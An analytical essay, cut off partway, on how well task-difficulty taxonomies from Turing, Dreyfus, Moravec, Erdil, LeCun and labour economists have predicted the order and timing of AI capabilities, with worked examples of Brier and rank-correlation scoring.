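# How well task-difficulty taxonomies have predicted which capabilities AI acquires next

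## What a claim about task difficulty predicts and how to score it

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that AI researchers in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022, but to match the best students in the Putnam, a North American mathematics competition, only around 2050. The mathematics came first. In December 2025 an AI system solved all twelve of that year's Putnam problems, according to its developer, Axiom, in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that a year later people could still fold plain towels faster than a purpose-built robot.

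The researchers' ranking is an example of a task-difficulty taxonomy, a rule that sorts tasks into easier and harder for machines based on their descriptions. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed such rules for about seventy years. Some rules have only two classes, such as work that follows explicit instructions and work that does not. Others rank every task on a list or give each one a number. In every case, people apply the rule before a machine has done the task. Workers and governments rely on these rules to guess which jobs will change, and AI developers have written safety policies around descriptions of dangerous tasks, so it matters how often the rules are right.

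Many of the economists' taxonomies use descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. A researcher can rate how well a machine could perform each task or skill, then combine the ratings by occupation.

### Boundaries, orders and dates

A task taxonomy predicts nothing until someone turns it into a testable claim about events. People have done this in three ways.

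A **boundary claim** is a claim that machines cannot do a kind of task, either at all or for the foreseeable future. One machine that does the task refutes it. No evidence can confirm it as clearly, because machines that fail at a task this year may succeed at it next year. People who say "for the foreseeable future" also seldom name a year, so whoever checks the claim later has to decide how far ahead they meant.

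An **order prediction** is a claim that machines will master one task before another. It needs no dates, and it can be proved wrong as soon as machines master one of the tasks. For example, a forecaster who predicts that machines will master laundry before the Putnam is wrong if a machine matches the best Putnam entrants while robots still fold too slowly. While machines can do neither task, the pair provides no evidence for or against the prediction.

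A **timing prediction** gives a date by which machines will master a task. Careful forecasters attach a probability to the date. The years 2022 and 2050 above are medians, the points at which the researchers as a group thought success as likely as not. If such forecasts are good, machines should master about half of all tasks after their median dates, so one late result is only weak evidence of bad forecasting.

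A taxonomy can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster predicts that machines will master one task in 2020 and a second in 2040, and that a third will remain impossible for a century. Machines then master the first in 2010, the second in 2012 and the third in 2014. The forecaster got the order right, but the two dates were off by 10 and 28 years, and the boundary claim about the third task was false. A colleague who predicted 2012 for all three would have been within two years on every date but would not have predicted the order.

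Whether errors in order or in timing matter more depends on the decision. A government choosing which of two trades to retrain people for can use a forecast with inaccurate dates if the order is right. A company that needs a safeguard in place before AI can help with an attack needs an accurate date.

### Hard for people and hard for machines

The easiest way to guess which tasks will be hard for machines is to look at which are hard for people. By that measure, AI should master laundry long before the Putnam. The Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) lists 4,335 entrants, a median score of 2 points out of 120, and a top score of 110. The laundry task required only the skill of the median clothing-store employee.

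Difficulty for people and difficulty for an AI system diverge even within a single exam. Axiom's system writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. On one calculus problem, proving a fact that a person would accept at a glance took more than 60 lines of Lean. On a problem about counting arrangements, the company's mathematicians and the system found the same idea, which fits in a couple of paragraphs of English, but the Lean proof was 2,054 lines long and took 518 minutes to produce. Yet the system took five hours to solve a number theory problem that almost everyone in the office had failed to solve. It also solved a geometry problem and a game problem that the staff had thought out of reach.

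Some of this difficulty comes from Lean rather than the mathematics. A system that wrote its proofs in English would not have needed those 60 lines, though a person would have had to check the proofs. The required form of the answer is therefore part of what makes a task hard, and a description that omits it is incomplete. The company concluded that nobody yet has a theory of which features make a problem hard for an automated prover.

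Ranking tasks by how hard humans find them is still a taxonomy, though an easy one to make. It may work well for some groups of tasks, but it is a guess about machines and needs testing like any other.

### Feasible and in use

A task is feasible when AI is technically able to do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the stricter definition given to researchers surveyed in 2016: a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. Whether AI is actually used for a task also depends on price, law, and customer demand, among other factors.

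Use is easier to observe than feasibility. Companies publish sales and deployments, but few announce what they could build in a year if they tried. Levermore (2023), who later checked the survey's forecasts, pointed out that a public success shows a task is feasible, but a task may be feasible without one. A count of feasible milestones based on the public record will therefore tend to be too low.

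A narrow version of a task can be in commercial use while the full task has only been shown to work in the lab. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) graded robot tasks on a scale that puts use after feasibility, running from early research through "validated in lab" and pilot deployment to full commercial production. In February 2026 it placed basic laundry folding at "validated in lab", although DYNA Robotics' robots had already folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients. Those towels were uniform and simple, whereas the grade covered the whole range of ordinary clothes.

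The wording of the task matters as much as the range of items. Rivière and Denain allowed a robot to be up to ten times slower than an average person, while the 2016 survey required the speed of a shop employee. Both tasks are called folding laundry, but a robot can nearly meet the first description and still be far from meeting the second. The towel robot that DeGeurin describes, built by the French startup Gobano Robotics, worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a success rate of 99.5%, by the company's figures, but at 68% of a human worker's throughput. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, relays another company's count of 1,860 garments folded in 20 private homes, without a comparison to human speed. Laundry robots are thus in use on a small scale, but none has been shown to meet the survey's milestone.

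Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight Putnam problems within the exam's time limit and the other four over the following days. At ten points a problem, eight complete solutions are worth 80, and the best student scored 110. If the time limit is part of the task, the system did not match the best student. But the survey's definition gave a laboratory up to a year to close such a gap, and either way the achievement came more than two decades before the median date.

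### Scoring probabilities

When forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take three invented forecasts that a task will be feasible by the end of 2025:

| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Feasible (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
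| 60% | Not feasible (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 20% | Not feasible (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14, where lower is better. For comparison, Levermore says that a forecaster who is fully confident in everything that happened scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

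Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In the table, the 60% forecast accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total. A boundary claim amounts to a forecast of 0%, so it adds 1 to the sum before averaging if the task is feasible by the given date.

Squaring also means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

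### Scoring an order

For order predictions the measure is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far two orderings of the same items agree. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly reversed orders, and a random order averages 0. In the most common version, Spearman's, one takes the difference *d* between each task's predicted and actual place, squares the differences and adds them up. For *n* tasks without ties,

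rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

With five tasks the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. Here is one predicted order with two possible outcomes:

| Task | Predicted place | Actual place, outcome 1 | Actual place, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In outcome 1, two pairs of neighboring tasks swap places. The squared differences sum to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. In outcome 2, the task the forecaster thought easiest arrives last, and the other four tasks each move up one place. The squared differences sum to 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, and the correlation is 0.

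The zero for outcome 2 comes from one badly misplaced task. The forecaster had B, C, D and E in the right order, and six of the ten possible pairs were correct. Kendall's version of the measure, which subtracts the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones, gives 0.2 for outcome 2 and 0.6 for outcome 1. Correlations from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same version, and it also helps to check which tasks were out of place.

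Real lists also include tasks that machines have not yet mastered. Analysts can rank these tasks as tied for last, but the score then gives no information about their order. If machines have mastered only a few tasks on a list, the score can support only a weak conclusion.

### Why a score needs a rival

Neither number means much until it is compared with the score of a random ordering, which is the least a taxonomy has to beat. AI could master five tasks in 120 different orders, and eight of those would have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given prediction. A random prediction would therefore do as well as outcome 1 about one time in fifteen. With thirty tasks, a random prediction would almost never score that high.

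A tougher baseline gives every task the same date, or the same probability of arriving by a given date. This tests whether the sorting adds anything to a general sense of how fast AI is moving. In the Brier example, one task in three became feasible, and a flat forecast of one-third for each would have scored 0.22, so the forecaster's 0.14 reflects some knowledge of how the tasks differ. But if only one task in ten had arrived, a flat 10% forecast would have scored 0.09. A taxonomy that scored 0.12 would then have done worse than a forecast that makes no distinction between tasks, despite doing much better than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance. The comparison is fair only if someone fixes the flat forecast in advance, for instance from the success rate on an earlier list, because choosing it afterwards gives it the benefit of hindsight.

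Levermore built two other baselines from the forecasts. One shuffled the dates among the milestones, which randomizes the order but keeps the overall pace. The other multiplied every waiting time by the same factor, so only the pace changed. Comparing the original forecasts with each baseline helps separate skill at ordering from skill at timing.

Where people have measured performance for some years, a forecaster can also extend the trend in past scores to find the year in which it crosses the human level, without any theory of why the task is hard. This method is a serious alternative to a taxonomy. Grace and colleagues cite a long-running study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and they note that AI performance in game-playing and computer vision had followed fairly regular trends. But extrapolation requires past scores. A taxonomy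 that worked would be most useful for tasks that nobody has measured, where a forecaster may have only a description of the task.

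## Arguments from principle about what machines find hard

The earliest taxonomies were based on arguments about what a machine is or how people think, not on measurements. They predicted what machines would do last or never.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, listed things that people said a machine would never do. Some concerned character and feeling: being kind, friendly, beautiful or resourceful, having a sense of humour, falling in love, making someone fall in love with it, and enjoying strawberries and cream. The rest were closer to abilities: showing initiative, knowing right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, thinking about itself, making mistakes, behaving in as many ways as a person, and doing something really new.

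Turing noted that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for a slightly different one. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He thought many of the machines' limits came from their small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits, and a machine with so little storage could not behave in many different ways.

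This reply shows only that the claims lacked support, and some have no agreed test. But at least two turned out to be false. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes an early checkers program that beat a former state champion after adjusting its own scoring of positions, a form of learning from experience. In 1996 another program proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and the proof was new by any ordinary standard.

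Forecasters have continued to generalize from what existing machines can do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering.

Turing also answered the argument that humans cannot be machines because nobody can write down what a person should do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. Even if no complete set of rules of conduct exists, people may still be governed by laws of behaviour.

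### Dreyfus's four classes

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built a taxonomy on the same observation about rules. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, sorted intelligent activity into four classes. He revised them in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*:

| Class | What marks it | Examples | Prospects for computers |
|---|---|---|---|
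| Associationistic | Meaning and situation do not matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple-formal | Explicit rules, fully calculable | Tic-tac-toe, theorems with a mechanical proof procedure, reading typed pages | Good |
| Complex-formal | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to go through | Chess, go, theorems without such a procedure | Partial |
| Nonformal | Meaning depends on a situation that nobody has spelled out | Natural language, riddles, varied and distorted patterns | None |

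Dreyfus argued that programs could not handle tasks in the nonformal class because they would face a regress. The meaning of a remark about a knife depends on whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating room or a fight. A program can identify the setting from certain features, but which features matter depends on a wider setting, which the program needs another rule to recognize. Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they are always in some situation already, with bodies and needs that make certain facts stand out.

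Chess has explicit rules, but the number of positions grows exponentially as a program looks further ahead, so programmers used rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine. Dreyfus argued that these rules of thumb relied on concepts that could not be fully formalized. In his view, a programmer could not define "danger" well without mentioning tempo and possible forced mates, and could not define those without eventually mentioning danger, so the program would either play crudely or get stuck in a loop.

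Dreyfus was right about the near future. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and no program came close. But an MIT program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, followed the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess" with "Nor Can Dreyfus". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. According to Moravec, it examined 200 million positions a second, and its builders had not tried to make it form abstract strategies or see patterns as people do. It won through speed and hand-tuned scoring, without the human sense of the whole board that Dreyfus thought a champion would need.

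The nonformal class fared worse as a limit on what machines can do. Language models now translate and converse fluently. Dreyfus gave cursive handwriting as a case where programs that trace lines and gaps break down. But an AI system now transcribes the abbreviated Latin of medieval notaries at Notre-Dame, recognizing 88% to 94% of characters, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026).

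In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) called his book "a view of a bygone period of history", since the attempt to build intelligence from rules and facts had by then failed. That defence is partly fair. Nobody wrote down rules that made a computer fluent in English. Language models learned from examples, which is how Dreyfus said people acquire nonformal skills, and in 1972 he had left open whether a "child computer" could become intelligent by learning. But his claim covered digital computers in general. In 1965 he wrote that major progress on the two hard classes would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and language models run on digital ones. Turing's distinction fits them well, because the arithmetic inside a model follows exact laws even though nobody has given it rules of conduct for conversation.

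The taxonomy did better at predicting the order in which programs would master tasks. Tic-tac-toe came before chess, and chess before fluent translation. Go is an exception, because programs recognized objects in photographs well several years before one beat a top go player in 2016. The taxonomy also benefited from Dreyfus's freedom to reclassify tasks. In 1965 he listed checkers as simple-formal, after a program had played it well, and explained that it needed less pruning than chess. By 1972 he was discussing it with the complex-formal games. If the author can reclassify a task after seeing how programs perform, success on that task is weak evidence about the classes.

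### Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus remarked in passing that nonformal activity is more primitive than formal activity, appearing earlier in both evolution and childhood. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, built an account of difficulty on that idea. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers" but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox.

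His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built that experience into large parts of the human brain. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that these skills seem easy to them, while reasoning seems hard because they are bad at it.

In 1998 Moravec tried to quantify the difference. The retina performs about a million edge or motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion. Deep Blue had matched Kasparov with about a thirtieth of that. Moravec inferred that even the best chess player can effectively apply only a small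 part of the brain's power to chess, so a machine can catch up early.

He then pictured human skills as a landscape and computers as water slowly flooding it. Higher ground represents tasks that people do better and that machines reach later.

| Ground | Tasks | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowlands | Arithmetic, rote memorization | Flooded decades before Moravec wrote |
| Foothills | Chess, theorem proving | Chess in 1997; all twelve Putnam problems in 2025 |
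| Peaks | Locomotion, hand-eye coordination, social interaction | Fluent conversation, but robots still slower than people at folding laundry |

Much of what the table appears to get right had already happened by 1998, when the lowlands were under water and Deep Blue had won. The real predictions were that theorem proving would be finished before the peaks, and that the peaks would go under within another half century, or by about 2048. It is too early to judge the date, but the predicted order has held for hand-eye coordination. The order is less clear for social interaction, because chatbots were holding fluent conversations before any machine could solve a whole Putnam paper. However, conversation is only part of social interaction, and "theorem proving" could mean anything from the algebra proof of 1996 to the hardest problems in mathematics.

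### Did anyone test it?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody had tested the paradox and that it has no predictive power. He was addressing its popular form, that tasks hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa. To test that, a researcher would sample tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two ratings.

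Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox looks true because of which tasks researchers choose to study. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and nobody finds them interesting. Others seem hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

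An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are then uncorrelated. If researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only five that are easy for both and five that are hard for both, the correlation among those 60 is −0.67. The paradox would seem well supported, although the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated across all 100 tasks.

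This is a good objection to the popular form. It is weaker against what Moravec wrote in 1988, which compared two groups of skills and did not cover all tasks. The fact that tic-tac-toe is easy for everyone doesn't affect whether machines would master checkers before they could move around like a toddler. Narayanan also argued that reasoning cannot be easy for AI, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which AI researchers count as hard for machines. Moravec would have agreed about common sense. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he complained that AI programs had none and might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

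Computer vision is a stronger counterexample. It was one of Moravec's hard skills, but object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, more than a decade before AI mastered competition mathematics. Narayanan pointed out that the main ideas behind this advance existed before *Mind Children*, and warned that robotics could improve just as suddenly. So the old skills Moravec grouped together are arriving at different times, with perception early and manual skill late.

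In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning able to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". By December 2026 AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so his claim is now too sweeping for scientific research. His suggested explanation has held up better. He wrote that AI may learn slowly in law because there is no immediate way to tell which of a million legal arguments are good. Progress has been fast in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

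His group of tasks that are hard for both also needs care, because a problem can stay unsolved for reasons other than difficulty. In autumn 2026 people used general-purpose AI models to break dozens of historical ciphers. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a coded military letter written in 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals, and had a solution in six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reported that the model worked from a blurry reproduction printed in 1969, and that it both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which usually takes different specialists. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

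The letter looked harder than it was because it had gone unsolved for two centuries. Church told AFP that traditional methods work on such ciphers but take so much labour that historians leave many of them alone. This one might have taken weeks without digital tools. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, attributed AI's success at codebreaking to its strength in searching and testing, though readers questioned the solution he cited.

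None of this refutes Narayanan's example of ancient scripts. A cipher usually hides a message in a known language, and a correct solution produces readable text. An undeciphered script may record an unknown language and survive in only a few short inscriptions, so a proposed reading is hard to check. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because, similarly, there is too little relevant data to help AI with them.

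### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, tried to turn the paradox into a rule for sorting tasks that nobody had automated yet. Erdil argued that a skill's age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Evolution will have refined a skill heavily only if the skill is old and being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce.

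Erdil compares the resources that people and AI systems use to learn. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so growing up takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations of learning. The best AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computation, and much more data than a person does. Erdil argues that where people still did better, the brain had to be using better algorithms. The genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so evolution refined how the brain is built and how it learns. Natural selection favored better seeing and moving for long enough to refine the brain for them, but this didn't happen for algebra.

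Machines should therefore master a task earlier if evolution did little to refine it, and if they can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Erdil added that AI should take over a task earlier the wider the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, which an observer can check without knowing any evolutionary history. People differ enormously, for example, in how much mathematical research they produce, but not in how efficiently their bodies use energy.

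He named the tasks he expected to go earlier:

- abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- parts of senior management that people can do remotely

Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later, because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but Erdil did not count their jobs as physically demanding in this sense.

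One reader objected to the variation clue because Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are far better than the median person at physical skills that robots still lack. Another reader replied that those sports are new, and that people vary less at old skills like walking and running. The marathon record is about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player could not beat a champion even with 4.5 times as long for each move. This reply defends the clue only by relying on how long ago a skill evolved, and the clue was attractive because it seemed to work without that information. Erdil treated variation as one signal among several.

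Two years on, the broad order of the predictions looks right. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics and software and slowly in manual work. Language models were already writing code in December 2024, so the software prediction was not bold. The science prediction was bolder, because a prominent exposure score had treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that language models would struggle with a job. Erdil argued the reverse in 2025, and the results in mathematics favour him, although much laboratory science also involves manual work. He did not rank the tasks on his early list, so it does not predict whether, say, novels or management would come first.

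Dates are harder to get from this kind of reasoning. In a 2025 essay, Erdil assumed that researchers would match the brain's algorithms after using some total amount of computation. He placed that total between what they had already used, 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and a ceiling of 10⁴⁵ set by the whole of evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely and the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is at most 20%, because the growth covers three of at least fifteen powers of ten. He halved this figure to allow for errors in the model, then added that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%. The biology does not determine how the probability is spread over the range, and a different spread would give a different date.

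### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a different source of difficulty: the number of steps in a task. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on what came before. In a post that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

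(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Training can make *e* smaller, LeCun wrote, but cannot remove the problem, and a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculated that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct answer would fall to half after about 70 tokens, and with 0.1% after about 700. Miranda also noted that the formula assumes the error rate stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption.

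In this form the argument is testable. If the steps are alike, a system that completes 90% of 100-step tasks should complete 81% of 200-step tasks and 35% of 1,000-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, directly tested LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models did not have to plan or remember any facts. Nearly all were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so LeCun's assumption was too optimistic for these models. Part of the decline came from models making more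 mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers confirmed by planting errors in the record of earlier turns.

But earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of models that reason in writing before they answer, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These models still write one token at a time, so they reached that length without the design change LeCun called for. Sinha and colleagues also drew a hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can manage. At a success rate of 50%, the longest such task is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the model's accuracy per step. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% lengthens that task from 69 steps to 693, though the gain would barely show on a test of single steps.

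Later evidence is mixed. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reported that accuracy on arithmetic procedures fell by about 43 percentage points on average as the procedures grew from 5 steps to 95, and that models rarely recovered from an error within a single answer. That supports LeCun's third assumption. But *LEAD* (2026) found that errors cluster on a few hard steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. A model may be more likely to complete a long task made of easy steps than a short one with a single hard step.

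Recovery from errors matters most for the claim that long tasks are out of reach. Miranda proposed comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system that has made an error recovers with probability *r* at each step. If the error rate per step is *e*, the chance of being on track after many steps settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, it settles at about 91%.

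When a program checks each step, an AI system can discard a faulty step and try again. Axiom's system had such a checker when it wrote its 2,054-line Putnam proof. With a 1% chance of error per line and no way to redo faulty lines, it would have produced a correct proof about once in a billion attempts.

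## The routine and non-routine framework

Dreyfus thought computers would fail at tasks whose rules nobody could spell out. Economists later built a taxonomy on a similar idea and used it to explain changes in American jobs. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them in code. A dull task can therefore be non-routine, and they put cleaning offices, which many people find dull, in that category.

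They also separated manual tasks from tasks that consist of handling information or dealing with people:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labor. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
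| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labor. | Janitorial services, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" argued that a programmer has to tell a computer what to do in every situation that may arise. An engineer could do this for a machine that moves windshields into place on an assembly line, but nobody could do it for driving through city traffic or reading the scrawl on a personal check, although most adults find both easy. The paper allowed that there were some ways around the problem, since engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings, and a cash machine can replace much of a bank teller's work without checking signatures or making polite conversation.

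The claim that computers cannot do non-routine tasks is nearly true by definition. It follows if "non-routine" means that nobody can write the program, and if a computer can do a task only when someone has written out the rules. We can test whether the authors put the right tasks in each class, and whether computers do need written rules.

### The American data, 1960 to 1998

The authors put their classes into a simple model of the economy, in which output depends on routine and non-routine work:

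output = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β

Here *R* is routine labor, *N* is non-routine labor, *C* is computers, and β is the weight of non-routine work, between 0 and 1. The equation adds *C* to *R* because computers and routine workers are interchangeable in the model. Employers therefore pay for routine work only what the equivalent computing would cost. If computing becomes 1% cheaper, routine pay falls by 1%, and non-routine pay rises relative to routine pay by 1/β percent, or 2% if β is one-half. Some workers then move from routine to non-routine work.

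To test this, they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET, in which government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They picked one rating to represent each of five kinds of task. For example, the need for mathematics represented non-routine analytic work, and finger dexterity represented routine manual work. They matched the ratings to census and survey records of workers from 1960 to 1998, and scaled them so that the 1960 average for each kind of task was 50.

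| Kind of task | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | 46.2 | 41.3 |

The timing fits the explanation, since both kinds of routine work were still growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. The later shifts were concentrated in industries that computerized quickly. An industry whose work was 10 percentage points more routine in 1960 ranked an average of 19 places higher out of 100 in computer use by 1997. However, routineness accounted for only a tenth of the variation in computer use among industries.

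Over the same years, employers' demand for college graduates grew relative to their demand for other workers. The paper's main estimate was that its model could explain 60% of this shift between 1970 and 1998. Changes in the mix of occupations that the authors could link to computers explained only 20% to 25% of the shift over the whole period. Adding changes within occupations and looking only at the last two decades raised the share to between 60% and 90%. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001), an earlier version of the paper, had put the explained share at 30% to 40%. The authors called the calculations for computers illustrative because they treated computer use as causing changes in tasks, although firms decide on both together.

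They also chose their classes knowing how the period had turned out, so later data make a fairer test. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor reported that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs, many of them heavy in routine work, fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. Middle-wage jobs also fell as a share of employment in all 16 European countries he examined. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), Autor later used a language model to classify the tasks added to or removed from American job descriptions between 1977 and 2018. Of the tasks removed, 64.5% were routine, while 75.6% of those added were abstract, meaning they required creativity, reasoning or interpersonal skill. The first figure is harder to interpret because the article doesn't give the routine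 share of all tasks in 1977.

The framework was less useful for predicting what would happen to particular workers. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work around 1980. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, found that accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%. They argue that the outcomes differed because software took over the accounting clerks' simplest tasks but the inventory clerks' most skilled ones, so fewer people could do accounting work and more could do inventory work.

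The framework describes the late twentieth century well. It identifies the kinds of work that shrank and the industries where computers spread, though how much of the demand for graduates it explains is uncertain. But these data show how firms used computers, and they would look much the same whether non-routine tasks were impossible for machines or merely too expensive to automate at the time.

### Left turns and tacit knowledge

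Levy and Murnane developed the argument about driving in a 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*. They imagined programming a computer to replace the driver of a bakery truck. They wrote that one could start with a video camera and other sensors, but that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) quotes the passage.

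Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, arranged tasks in order of how hard they were to program:

1. Programmers can work out the rules for some tasks from the logic of the task, as with arithmetic or issuing a boarding pass.
2. For others, a statistical model can estimate the rules from past cases. The mortgage company Fannie Mae had software that weighed fourteen items in an application to predict whether the borrower would default.
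3. For the hardest tasks nobody could find rules in either way. The examples were writing a legal brief and making the left turn.

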